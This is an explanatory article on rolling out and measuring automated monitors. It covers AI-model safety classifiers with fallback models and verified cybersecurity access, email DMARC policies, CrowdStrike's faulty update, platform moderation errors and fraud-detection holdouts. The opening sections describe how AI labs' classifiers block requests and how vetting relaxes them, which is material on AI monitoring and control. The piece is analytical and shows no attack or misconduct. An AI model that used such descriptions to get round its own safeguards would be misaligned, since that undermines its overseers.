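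Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it published no miss rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85 percent came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one. An operator should publish the miss rate before and after it narrows a block, just as it should publish the false positive rate when it widens one.

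One of the launch safeguards, which covered work on building advanced language models, was invisible to users. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Hiding a block may slow down attackers by giving them no signal to learn from, but it also stops honest users from complaining, and their complaints are one of the few ways an operator learns about wrong blocks after leaving shadow mode.

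### Fallback to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and by August it was Opus 5 for biology. Someone asking about mitochondria loses very little, since the weaker model can explain them too, but someone trying to design a dangerous virus loses access to the abilities that Anthropic was worried about.

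A monitor can also justifiably block at a lower chance of harm if the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. In the shared-folder example, blocking was worthwhile once the chance of harm passed 1 percent. If a fallback cut the time lost to a wrong block from 5 minutes to 1, that threshold would drop to 0.2 percent. This is a sensible reason for Anthropic to have set its filters cautiously, but it holds only if the weaker answer is nearly as useful, which it often isn't for a drug designer.

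Fallback can also spoil a test, because a score that mixes answers from two models doesn't measure either one. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Security professionals run into the same problem while working. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which Opus 5.5's safeguards stopped an answer and Opus 4.8 took over. The user saw a message that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a block. A wrong block is therefore hard to fix, because rewording the request may not help.

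### Verified access

Professional security testers ask many of the same questions as criminals. A classifier that uses only the conversation can't always tell the two apart, at any threshold, so laboratories have begun to check who the user is.

*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and offers verified professionals fewer blocks. The program has had three tiers since October, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's help page, organisations that use its API or enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while independent researchers and bug hunters can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic offers its most capable cybersecurity and biology model, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations. A similar programme gives life scientists filters that permit more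 biology.

Vetting users can lower the chance that a request with a given classifier score is harmful. Suppose a score is 200 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 requests from the public is harmful, a request with that score has about a 2 percent chance of being harmful. If vetting cuts the base rate to 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.2 percent. With a blocking threshold of 1 percent, the monitor should block the request from a member of the public but allow the same request from a vetted user.

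Verification stops the monitor from blocking one group of people, but doesn't always remove it. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes an exchange in which specialists get models without the usual filters and accept closer surveillance of their activity. The monitor goes back to flagging, and a person can investigate if a vetted account starts to behave strangely, for instance because someone has stolen it.

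OpenAI uses similar methods. Cunningham and colleagues note that its biology filter has two tiers, the first of which is a fast classifier that only decides whether a conversation is about biology. When OpenAI introduced trusted access for cybersecurity, it warned that its monitors might affect legitimate security work while it calibrated them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September and is the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which is the reverse of relaxing blocks for verified users.

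OpenAI also released the capability in stages. Before the launch, it planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. If a monitor fails during a release like this, the failure involves a small group that the company knows how to contact.

Vetting can turn away an honest researcher who has no employer to vouch for them, and it can admit a careful criminal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, and so which ones have an advantage. An operator that uses verified access to justify a high false positive rate should therefore measure how many applicants it wrongly rejects and how long the others wait, because a block that takes three weeks to lift is a serious restriction,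 even for someone who is eventually approved.

### Why many email domains never start blocking

DMARC, a public standard for checking where email comes from, has these stages written into it. Anyone can send a message that appears to come from a bank's address, so DMARC lets the owner of a domain such as bank.example publish instructions for how other mail systems should handle messages that fail the check. According to Valimail, which sells DMARC services, the owner can choose "none" (monitor the message but take no action), "quarantine" (mark it as spam) or "reject" (block it).

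The "none" setting is a shadow mode in which mail that fails the check still arrives, and receiving systems can send the owner reports on what failed. The owner can use these reports to find legitimate senders that fail, such as a payroll company that sends mail on the bank's behalf, and correct their settings before any mail is quarantined or rejected. The original standard also has a percentage setting, so an owner can quarantine 10 percent of failing messages, look for problems and then raise the figure. The owner can return to an earlier setting by editing the record.

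Many domain owners have not moved past "none", the policy that only monitors. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* examined the 1.8 million most popular domains. The share with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1 percent in 2023 to 52.1 percent in early 2026. But 29.2 percent of all the domains, more than half of those with a record, were still at "none", and only 22.9 percent had a policy of quarantine or rejection.

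Other counts differ because they cover different domains. In an Internet Society sample, 58.1 percent of domains had a record, and 64 percent of those had a policy of quarantine or rejection. A table compiled by DMARCguard includes a crawl of 73.3 million domains, most of them far less popular. Only 14.9 percent of the domains in that crawl had a record, and 2.5 percent were set to "reject".

One reason for the delay is that the rules don't require enforcement. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require DMARC from bulk senders, but they accepted a record set to "none", which doesn't block mail. Berezin, in an article that the Internet Society also published, found that many domain owners set their record to "none" and went no further. Of 458,467 domains with a record, 46.9 percent fully enforced it, down 0.44 percentage points in a month.

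Berezin also found that the most common record contained only the version number and "none". This record, or a variant without the final semicolon, appeared on 90,746 domains, about one in five. It contains no address for reports, so the domain's owner never receives any. These domains are in a shadow mode that gives their owners no evidence, and the owners could leave them there for ten years without learning whether it was safe to block.

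Fear explains much of the rest. Verkh's *Why 95% of Domains Never Reach DMARC Enforcement* describes teams who worry that customer invoices will bounce and somebody will lose their job. They plan to enforce the policy once they are sure everything is set up correctly, but they don't read the data that could make them sure. A company also loses money that week if it rejects its own invoices, whereas a forged message mostly hurts the stranger who believes it.

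A monitor can stay in shadow mode because nobody looks at the results, in which case it costs money and protects no one. An operator can avoid this by setting an end date for shadow mode and naming the person who must then decide whether the monitor should block. That person may decide that it should only ever flag, which is also a good result.

### Updates need stages too

After a monitor reaches the final stage, its operator still adds rules, adjusts thresholds and retrains it, and each change can introduce errors that the earlier tests didn't cover. The most expensive example comes from CrowdStrike, an American company whose Falcon software detects and blocks attacks on computers.

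On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software a small file for recognising a new kind of attack. The file crashed Windows computers, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

CrowdStrike's investigation found that the new detection rules used 21 inputs, while Falcon, the program on each computer, supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. An automated checker should have rejected the file containing the rules, but the checker was also faulty. Similar files had worked since March, and the company trusted both the checker and that record.

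CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it treated these files as data and sent them to everyone at once, because new attacks spread quickly and customers wanted immediate protection. Customers who had chosen an older version of the software received the faulty file anyway.

The need for speed can justify shortening the stages, but it did not justify skipping them here, because the computers crashed almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of those machines and waited ten minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged release for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

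The rollback also failed on many computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed on starting often couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to visit many of them and delete the file by hand. An AI monitor's off switch therefore shouldn't depend on the monitor. An operator should be able to disable blocking even when the monitor is down or is blocking the operator's own commands.

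A change to an AI monitor, such as one new sentence in a classifier's instructions, can look as minor as CrowdStrike's file. The safest method is to run the new version in shadow mode while the old one keeps blocking, and have people read only the cases where the two disagree. If the versions disagree on 1 action in 1,000, the company with 100,000 actions a day would have 100 cases a day to read, which takes less than an hour. The new version can then start blocking for 1 percent of users. An urgent fix might spend an hour at that stage instead of a week. An hour is long enough to catch a crash but not a small rise in wrong blocks, so the slower checks should continue after the release.

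## What happened when content platforms removed posts without human review?

In March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, YouTube sent home many of the people who reviewed its videos. Until then, software had flagged suspicious videos and reviewers had usually decided whether to remove them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would keep removals accurate but leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some would be harmless. It chose the second option, citing the safety of its community.

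The result is close to a natural experiment, because YouTube gave its monitor more power for a reason unrelated to the monitor's accuracy. The removal counts below come from Tubefilter (2020), and the appeal and reinstatement figures come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
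| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube had good reason to expect more mistaken removals when it let its software remove videos without human review. In a normal quarter, its reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had wrongly flagged. Without that review, the same kind of error took harmless videos offline.

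The 5.3 million extra removals in the second quarter could have included almost any number of extra mistakes between about 120,000 and 4.1 million. The high estimate assumes that the removals people appealed were typical of all removals, which would mean that about 1.5 million removals were wrong in the first quarter and 5.6 million in the second. Only 1.2 million of the extra removals would then have been harmful videos, so removing more videos would be justified only if leaving a harmful video up is at least 3.6 times as bad as taking a harmless one down. This estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The low estimate assumes that everyone with a harmless video appealed.

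YouTube accepted a lower level of accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than in other areas, and removals in those two areas more than tripled. They included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger children. YouTube also reduced the harm from wrong removals by limiting strikes, which are penalties that count towards losing a channel. If no person had reviewed a video, YouTube issued a strike only when it was very confident that the video broke the rules.

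YouTube lost reviewers and widened automated removal at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown, and the first quarter includes the last weeks of March, when reviewers were already leaving. Still, appeals succeeded twice as often, while the share of removals that people appealed hardly changed, which is good evidence that removals became less accurate.

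In September, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more reviewers. According to Tubefilter, he said the machines couldn't be as precise as humans. YouTube first assigned the returning reviewers to the areas where it thought they would make the most difference.

### Meta raises its thresholds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, narrowed its automated removals in January 2025. Its filters had scanned for every kind of violation, but would now focus on illegal content and severe violations. For lesser violations, Meta would usually wait until somebody reported a post. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also said the filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content", in a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

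According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. That would be hundreds of thousands of wrong removals a day. Meta audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many errors, and raised the thresholds of others. In some cases it also required more than one layer of review before a removal.

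Meta's moderation mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the fall at more than 75 percent. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta removed less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in early 2025, down from 730 million the quarter before, and that its removals for hateful content were the lowest since 2018.

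The share of removals that are wrong is a better test of whether the monitor improved than the number of mistakes. If that share fell from 15 to 10 percent and Meta removed the same amount of content, mistakes would fall by only a third. To cut mistakes by 75 percent, Meta would also have to remove over 60 percent less content. A higher threshold is supposed to reduce removals, but the harm that stays online then matters as much as the mistakes.

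Meta measures that harm by prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views that are views of violating content. For most kinds of violation it reported little change. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
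| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the rise. Most of the later jump may come from the new labelling, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives as the main cause. But Meta changed how it measures harm in the same year that it raised its thresholds, so outsiders can't work out how much harm the higher thresholds let through. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and this will make comparison with earlier years even harder.

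Prevalence also covers only content that the rules forbid, and Meta relaxed its rules on hate speech in the same announcement. Views of a comment that broke the rules in 2024 but is now allowed no longer count towards the figure. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. That count and Meta's steady prevalence figures could both be right.

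### Why platforms' error rates are hard to compare

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on their moderation twice a year, including their use of automation and its error rate, according to Social Media Today. These reports should help show how often automated moderation is wrong, but two platforms can follow the same law and publish figures that mean different things.

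The share of removals that software decides is hard to determine, even within one company. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software was the first to detect 95 percent of the videos YouTube removed, but a reviewer may have made the decision after the software flagged a video. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta wants to automate at least 90 percent for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. These figures aren't shares of removals, because a review request can end with the post staying up.

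Error rates vary even more with how a platform counts errors. A hypothetical platform has 10 million posts, 200,000 of them harmful. It removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them by mistake. Users appeal 3,000 removals and win half.

| What the platform counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong removals as a share of all posts | 0.1% |
| Removals reversed on appeal, as a share of removals | 1.5% |
| Wrong removals as a share of removals | 10% |
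| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 50% |
| Harmful posts left up, as a share of harmful posts | 55% |

All five figures describe the same platform in the same month, so a company that wants to look accurate can publish the first while its critics quote the fourth. Meta reported two of these figures together for the third quarter of 2025. It had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content, but about one in ten removals was a mistake. By mid-2026, the precision of its removals was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Nobody can calculate the miss rate from these reports, because prevalence measures the remaining views of harmful content, not the share of harmful posts that the monitor caught.

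A short spike in errors can also be hard to see in an average. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what Meta calls a very brief period. If false positives doubled for one day in a quarter, the quarterly total would rise by only about 1 percent.

Reported error rates also depend on who decides what counts as an error. One platform might have experts recheck a random sample of removals, while another counts only successful appeals and so treats every removal that nobody appealed as correct. Error rates can also vary by language. The Oversight Board warns in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that systems that handle a language or its context poorly both remove too much and miss too much. A platform whose users mostly write in English may therefore report a lower error rate than one that uses the same software for a wider range of languages.

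### Matching known images

Platforms let software block known images long before they trusted it to judge new ones. The software turns an image into a hash, a short string of data that identifies it, and compares the hash with a bank of hashes from images that people have already judged. Many hashes tolerate small changes, so a cropped or resized copy still matches. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, uses this method to find copies of known child sexual abuse images.

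Matching is easier to trust than classification because it only tests whether two images are the same, which anyone can check by looking at both. A classifier has to assess whether new content breaks a rule. Context almost never makes a copy of a child sexual abuse image acceptable, so blocking a correctly matched image is nearly always the right decision.

For most other content, whether a post breaks the rules depends on why someone shared it. A terrorist group's video of an attack breaks the rules when a supporter posts it, but a journalist may use the same clip to report on the group, and someone else may share it to condemn the attack. The hash is the same in all three posts. Whoever added the video to the bank judged the first kind of post, and the software applies that judgement to the other two.

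The original judgement can also be wrong, and then the software repeats the mistake for every copy. Suppose a bank holds 10,000 images and only 10 of them are there by mistake. If most images turn up five times but one of the ten goes viral with 50,000 copies, about half of removals will be wrong. So checking a sample of the bank doesn't show how often removals are correct.

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that turned the national police crest into a picture of officers beating someone on the ground. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, reports in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that a reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, even though Meta's process for such banks requires two reviewers to agree. Meta's software can check old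 posts as well as new ones against these banks, and it removed the cartoon in January 2022, sixteen months after the user posted it.

Meta also removed other people's posts of the same cartoon. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won, but the image stayed in the bank and the software kept treating it as forbidden. The user whose case reached the Board had lost the appeal because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule. Meta later admitted that this decision was also wrong. The successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta took it out only after the Board took up the case.

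Far fewer than 210 successful appeals should have been enough to pause the removals. If reviewers wrongly reverse 1 in 20 correct removals, the chance that the first five appeals against a truly forbidden image all succeed is about 1 in 3 million. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022) describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that works roughly this way. It pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals and a reasonable ratio of wins to losses, until someone has reviewed the image again. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt the feature, but declined to publish error rates for its banks, saying they would mislead without context. It also barred the Board from disclosing how many times Meta had removed the cartoon, so the public can't tell how many people lost the image and never appealed.

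### Wrongful account bans

Losing an account is much worse than losing a post. A person can lose photographs, customers and contacts at once, and often loses the means to tell anyone what happened. Since 2025, many users have accused Meta of banning them by mistake.

The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC, some of them after Meta accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. A former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, spent a month appealing against a ban over such an accusation, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked his account and upheld the ban. Meta then restored the account and apologised, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked about the case. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his online support groups for 12 days. Meta admitted to a problem with wrongly banned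 Facebook groups but denied that the problem was wider.

The complaints continued in 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud. A week after Hanson appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out further review. Also in March, the company announced that AI would get more say over which accounts break its rules and over appeals. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

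Meta replies that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. It also points out that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about, so those bans are not evidence against the new models. But the 13 percent reduction is relative. If human reviewers get 100 in 1,000 cases wrong, the new tools still get 87 wrong, and a user who loses a business to one of those errors may still need a person to correct it.

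None of this evidence gives a rate of wrongful bans. People whom Meta banned correctly can sign petitions too, and journalists choose the most striking cases. Meta's precision figures don't give this rate either, because they cover removed content, not banned accounts. The cases do show how much harm a single error can do, and that Meta sometimes found its mistake only after a journalist called.

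The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, from June 2026, reviews Meta's decision to permanently disable an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for taking too long to review the threats. It also objected that Meta had no option between a permanent ban and waiting for ordinary strikes to add up, and suggested that a long but temporary suspension might sometimes be fairer. A temporary suspension would also suit an automated monitor better, since a person could correct its mistakes before the user permanently lost the account.

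### What an appeal can and can't repair

Platforms often justify automated removal by pointing to users' ability to appeal. In the spring of 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos and restored 161,000 of them, or 1.4 percent, after users appealed. Appeals therefore corrected about one mistake in seven if 10 percent of the removals were wrong, and about one in 35 if half were.

A monitor that draws few appeals may therefore still make many mistakes, and most of its removals may be right even if a high share of appeals succeed. Appeals are more useful for noticing change, as when the success rate of appeals on YouTube doubled, or for finding one faulty entry in a bank. Even then, if the model that removed a post also judges the appeal with the same information, it will probably repeat its mistake, and the low success rate will make the monitor look accurate.

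Few people appeal, in part because many removals matter too little to the user. Only three people, for example, had viewed the Colombian cartoon when Meta removed it. Other users don't know that they have a case. Meta runs a short course that lets users clear a first minor violation, and it says nearly half of those who answered a question about it hadn't known the rule they broke. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the monitor applied it correctly. Some people can't appeal at all. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its first account case, and Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* quotes the Board's summary of complaints from users who had no way to appeal or never got an explanation.

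Better appeals would fix part of this. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons and people, rather than software, to review borderline cases first. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta promises that people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions. Whether to permanently delete an account that supports a family should count as one of those decisions.

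Even a perfect appeal takes time, and some posts are of little use a day later. On 17 October 2026, the No Kings movement held protests across the United States to encourage early voting. At about 1.30 in the afternoon, at the height of the events, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. It was visible again after about 90 minutes, Wallace reports, but the organisers couldn't get into it for several more hours. Meta first blamed unusually heavy activity. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. This was very quick compared with most appeals, but the organisers still lost the use of their account for the afternoon of the protests.

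Brazil's presidential election the same month led to a similar dispute. The campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring the opponent, while Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Meta's filing to the electoral court listed human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Two hours is much shorter than a week, but longer than the No Kings account was offline. For accounts like these, a person should review a block before it takes effect, unless waiting even a few minutes would put someone in danger.

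## How can accuracy be measured once the monitor is blocking?

A platform that removes a post by mistake still has the post, so a person can review it. A payment company has much less evidence about a card payment it refuses. If it allows a payment made with a stolen card, the cardholder usually notices the charge within weeks and disputes it. If nobody has disputed a payment after a couple of months, it was probably legitimate. But a blocked payment never appears on a statement, so the company doesn't find out whether it stopped a thief or the cardholder.

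Researchers call this the **selective labels** problem, because earlier decisions select which cases get a label (a known right answer). *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising it in machine learning. Their main example, also described in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is bail. A court can see whether a defendant it released came back for trial, but it can't know whether a defendant it kept in jail would have. Doctors have the same difficulty when only patients who already look ill get the definitive test.

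The payment company can still count the frauds it let through. It can't turn that count into a miss rate, because it doesn't know how many other frauds it stopped, and it can't calculate its precision or false positive rate. It also can't tell what would happen if it blocked less. Suppose it blocks payments that score above 50. It could work out the effect of blocking everything above 40, because it allowed the payments between 40 and 50 and knows how they turned out. But if shops complain about refused customers and ask for a threshold of 70, it has no outcomes for payments between 50 and 70. Complaints and appeals provide only some of the missing information, since most people never make one.

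### How blocking distorts the next model

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, describes retraining a model after a year of blocking. The method, the features and the amount of data were the same as the year before, but the new model did much worse, first in tests and then in live use. It had learned from payments that the old model had already filtered. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat didn't think that explained such a large drop.

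Suppose 1,000 payments come from an internet address in a different country from the card, and 800 of them are fraudulent. The old model blocks 900 of the payments, including 790 of the frauds. It allows the other 100 because other signs suggest they are legitimate, such as a long history with the shop, and only 10 of those are fraudulent. A new model that learns only from allowed payments will estimate the risk of fraud when the countries differ at 10 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent. If it replaces the old model, it will let through many of the frauds that the old one stopped.

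*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training only on accepted cases the naive solution. Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such corrections often don't work here, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. Reweighting needs at least a few cases of each kind, and a monitor that blocks every payment above 50 leaves no payments of that size to reweight.

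### Letting a few blocked payments through

The remedy is a **holdout**, a small random share of the payments that the monitor would block but that the company lets through to see what happens. In its simplest form, the method in Manapat's talk works like this:

1. The monitor scores each payment and decides whether it would block it.
2. For each payment it would block, the software draws a random number and releases a fixed share, for example 1 percent.
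3. The software records the score, the chance of release, the original decision and the final one.
4. The company waits for disputes. Manapat allows about 60 days.
5. The company weights each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release, so one released at 1 percent counts as 100.

Suppose the monitor would block 10,000 of a month's 10 million payments, and the company releases 1 percent of them, or 100 payments. If 60 of those turn out to be fraudulent, the estimated precision is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 50 to 70 percent. By that estimate, the 10,000 payments included about 6,000 frauds and 4,000 good payments.

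The same 100 payments provide estimates of the other error rates. If 4,000 of the payments that the monitor allowed were also fraudulent, there were about 10,000 frauds in all and the monitor missed 40 percent of them. It wrongly picked out 4,000 of about 9.99 million good payments, a false positive rate of 0.04 percent.

An interval 20 points wide may be narrow enough to decide whether to block. At 50 percent precision, blocking is worthwhile if a fraud does at least as much harm as a wrong refusal. At 70 percent, it is worthwhile even if a fraud does only 43 percent as much harm. A company that thinks a fraud does more harm than a wrong refusal can therefore keep blocking without releasing any more payments. But to check whether the monitor treats foreign cards fairly, it needs enough released payments on foreign cards, and 100 payments in total won't include many.

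At $100 each, the 60 frauds released for this measurement cost the company $6,000. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many releases, which raises the cost to about $24,000. The 40 good payments offset a little of the cost, because those shoppers could complete their purchases. Manapat imagines a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud let in on purpose, which would cover about 167 releases at this fraud rate and payment size. The shop usually bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a payment, so a payment company that runs a holdout on shops' sales should repay the shops for the fraud it releases.

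### Releasing more of the doubtful cases

A payment with a score near 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs money and teaches the company little. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold and very few at the top. The chances of release then differ, and the company has to use the weights to get the right answer:

precision = total weight of released frauds / total weight of all released payments

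The table splits the same 10,000 would-be blocks into two groups.

| | Just above the threshold | Very high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be blocks | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of release | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| Released | 90 | 10 |
| Fraudulent among those released | 36 | 9 |
| Weight of each | 66.7 | 400 |
| Estimated frauds | 2,400 | 3,600 |

Without weights, the precision estimate would be 45 percent, because 45 of the 100 released payments were fraudulent. With weights, it is 60 percent, as before. The interval is also about as wide as before, but the company has let through 45 fraudulent payments instead of 60.

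Large weights make the estimate unstable, though. If one more of the ten high-scoring payments had been good, the estimate would have dropped by four percentage points. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments. When Manapat's team first plotted the monitor's accuracy over a rolling 90 days, the line jumped up and down because single payments with very large weights entered and left the window.

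The weights also correct the training data. In the example of the mismatched countries, releasing a tenth of the 900 blocked payments would give 90 payments, 79 of them fraudulent. If each counts as ten, the new model learns the true risk of 80 percent. The company can also use the same records to test any number of new models and thresholds, whereas an ordinary live trial compares only the versions it includes.

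The calculation assumes that the released cases are independent, and card payments often aren't. A thief whose payment fails may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat therefore suggests releasing or blocking each checkout session as a whole. Otherwise a thief could also keep retrying until a payment was randomly released. Disputes are also an imperfect measure of fraud, because some cardholders never notice a false charge and others dispute purchases they made.

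Adyen, another payment company, uses a simpler version that it calls control traffic. It randomly picks a very small share of all payments and settles them whatever their risk score. Every payment has the same chance of being picked, so the company doesn't need weights, but the monitor would have blocked few of the payments it picks. If Adyen picked 1 in 1,000 of the 10 million payments above, it would get 10,000 payments, of which the monitor would have blocked only about ten.

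### How many good payments do monitors refuse?

Stripe's *How we built it*, from about 2023, reports that the company's fraud monitor, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments, and that around 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and lead to about 1,000 wrong blocks, so even if Radar caught every fraud, only about half of its blocks would be correct. Both figures are rounded, and the true share could be somewhat higher or much lower.

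Customer surveys show how a wrong refusal, or false decline, can hurt a shop. Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives*, from about 2015, found that 15 percent of legitimate American cardholders had at least one payment refused over suspected fraud in a year. The refused payments totaled $118 billion. After a refusal, 32 percent of those cardholders stopped shopping with the merchant and another 26 percent shopped there less. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, sponsored the report. The $118 billion also overstates lost sales, because some of these people will have paid with another card. But a company that counts only the profit on the refused sale will underestimate the cost of a wrong block if the customer never comes back.

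Some companies try to detect false declines from their overall figures. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* suggests that thresholds are probably too tight if the approval rate falls while the fraud rate stays level. But the same pattern appears when thieves attack more often and the monitor correctly stops them. A holdout can distinguish the two causes, because precision falls if the monitor has become too strict and rises if there is more fraud to catch.

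Sardine, which sells fraud software, recommends combining several imperfect methods. Besides a control group, it suggests testing rules on past payments, having staff re-examine refusals, surveying refused customers, and tracking blocked users who return and behave well. These cost less than letting fraudulent payments through for a control group, but they tend to miss customers who give up after one refusal and shop elsewhere, because those customers won't build up a good record or answer a survey.

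### Blocking, reviewing or checking identity

A payment company has alternatives to blocking a risky payment. According to Manapat, Radar lets a shop send payments of intermediate risk to a person for review. Review works better for a sofa that ships next week than for a gift card that a thief can spend in a minute. Radar can also require an extra identity check, such as 3-D Secure (3DS), a common online check in which the customer's bank may ask them to confirm the payment, for example in its app.

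Suppose a fraud costs $100 and a lost good sale costs $20. If the company can only allow or block, it should block when the chance of fraud is above 17 percent. Now suppose it can also use a check that stops 90 percent of thieves but makes 5 percent of good customers give up. The check is then the cheapest option when the chance of fraud is between about 1 and 66 percent, and the company should block outright only above that range.

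An identity check also leaves more evidence than a block does. If the customer passes, the payment goes through and the company can see whether anyone disputes it. If the customer gives up, the company still can't tell whether they were a thief or just someone who had left their phone in another room.

Deliveroo's *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023) describes how the food delivery company tested its rules for requiring 3DS. In late 2022, it exempted one group of users from a rule, kept another group under it, and compared the two. The company started with the rules that affected the most payments, partly because those tests produced results sooner. The exempted group is a holdout, although the rules impose a check instead of a block. Comparing the groups lets the company find out whether each rule prevents enough fraud to justify the trouble it causes.

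### The European fraud-rate exemption

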